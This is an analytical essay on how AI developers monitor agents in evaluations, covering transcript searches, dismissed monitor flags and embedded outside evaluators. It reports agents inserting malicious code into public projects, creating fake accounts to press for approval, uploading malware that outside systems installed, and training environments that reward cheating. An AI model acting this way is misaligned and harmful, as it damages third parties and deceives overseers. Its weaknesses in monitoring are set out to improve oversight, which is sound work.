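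In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press for approval. A maintainer of the project, who had no part in the trial, refused the code. This shows the value of requiring a person's approval before an action takes effect, but a trial's last safeguard should never be an outsider who doesn't know the trial is under way. The run also suggests that trials with paired approval should count only named reviewers, because an agent that can create accounts may be able to fake a second opinion.

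AISI rightly warns against treating its ten runs as typical of agents in ordinary use. The agent had open internet access, filters were missing, and errors in some prompts led it to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The invented trial's rate of 1 in 100 is much lower than AISI's 1 in 12, but neither is a reliable estimate for another agent in another trial.

### Transcripts missing from the search

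Before its July incidents came to light, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished. The company says it had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, especially those run by outside partners.

After OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents across six runs. In one run, the agent uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

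Having people audit a random sample of transcripts would have been impractical here. Six of the 141,000 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500, so reviewers would have needed a sample of about 23,000 for a 66% chance of including one, compared with 12 for AISI. The runs in Anthropic's incidents also lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, so watching one from start to finish would have taken two to five eight-hour shifts, with a handover between each.

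The search missed some transcripts because an AI agent helping with it had left out a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered this in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Reviewers can't find a bad run if it is missing from the list they sample from. Trial organisers should compare the number of runs the agents started with the number of transcripts available for review, which takes minutes.

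Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at 15 minutes each would have taken people more than 1,200 working years, so some automated review was unavoidable.

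But the result depends on a first scan that discarded 98% of the transcripts and on a model judging models like itself. That model might accept the same excuses as the agents it was checking, as the offline monitors did. People could read a small random sample of what each stage discarded, but they would probably miss incidents this rare.

### Correct flags that people dismissed

Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed training environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These environments are the simulated tasks from which models learn. Some reward cheating or contain tasks that can't be solved, and the company suspects these faults contribute to later misbehaviour.

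Anthropic gives no count of dismissed flags, so we can't calculate a detection rate. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to judge each flagged one. In April it froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Genuine faults were therefore common, so extreme rarity is unlikely to explain the reviewers' mistakes. Workload, vague criteria or a reluctance to remove a colleague's environment seem more plausible, but Anthropic hasn't said what the cause was.

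The company's remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag. A second reading of dismissed flags would also be worth trying. In the invented trial, the first reader would dismiss about 90 of the 100 flagged runs, including 2.4 of the 8 serious ones. With high dependence between the readers, a second reader would recover about 0.8 serious runs in 22 hours, or one for every 27 hours of work, compared with one for every 238 hours in a second reading of everything.

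Someone who neither built the task nor wants the agent released should reread the dismissed flags. This second reading should also be blinded, with some upheld flags mixed in so that the reader can't guess what the first reader decided.

### Outsiders with inside access

Most of what the public knows about this work comes from companies describing themselves. One response is to use embedded evaluators, whom Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, define as independent testers whose access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents is similar to its employees'. They recommend that evaluators examine, among other things, whether flags reach the right people and whether those people review them properly.

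In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a labelling fault that made some agents' activity much less likely to be monitored. More reviewers could not have fixed that fault, because the transcripts would not have reached them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from internal agents at four companies. A pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring found several more weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

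After the Hugging Face incident, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts than the company had first provided, but they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Like OpenAI's own reviewers, they also had more material than they could analyze themselves, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

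Larger projects have begun. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents will last at least eight weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models have tried to undermine their developers' controls. If those six only read transcripts, at 15 minutes per transcript, they would read about 14,000. Anthropic's main internal platform produces that many in under three minutes. Embedded evaluators are therefore more useful for testing monitors and reviewers, for example with planted failures, than for reading transcripts themselves.

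Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A review team that starts a month before launch would also be too late to catch harm an agent does during its own training and testing. Charnock and colleagues want outside assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They expect few organisations to be qualified at first, and evaluators may have to drop other work to carry out these assessments.

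Apollo and METR have a stake in this recommendation because they would do the work themselves. Still, the short visits found weaknesses that the companies hadn't, and preparing for a visit led one company to find an incident it had missed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings in their decisions.

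In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of four credible assessors but argues that their access is narrower than the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo can explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Evaluators would probably learn about long shifts, rushed reviews and pressure to dismiss flags mainly from such conversations, so this restriction could keep much of the missing information about staffing out of their reports.
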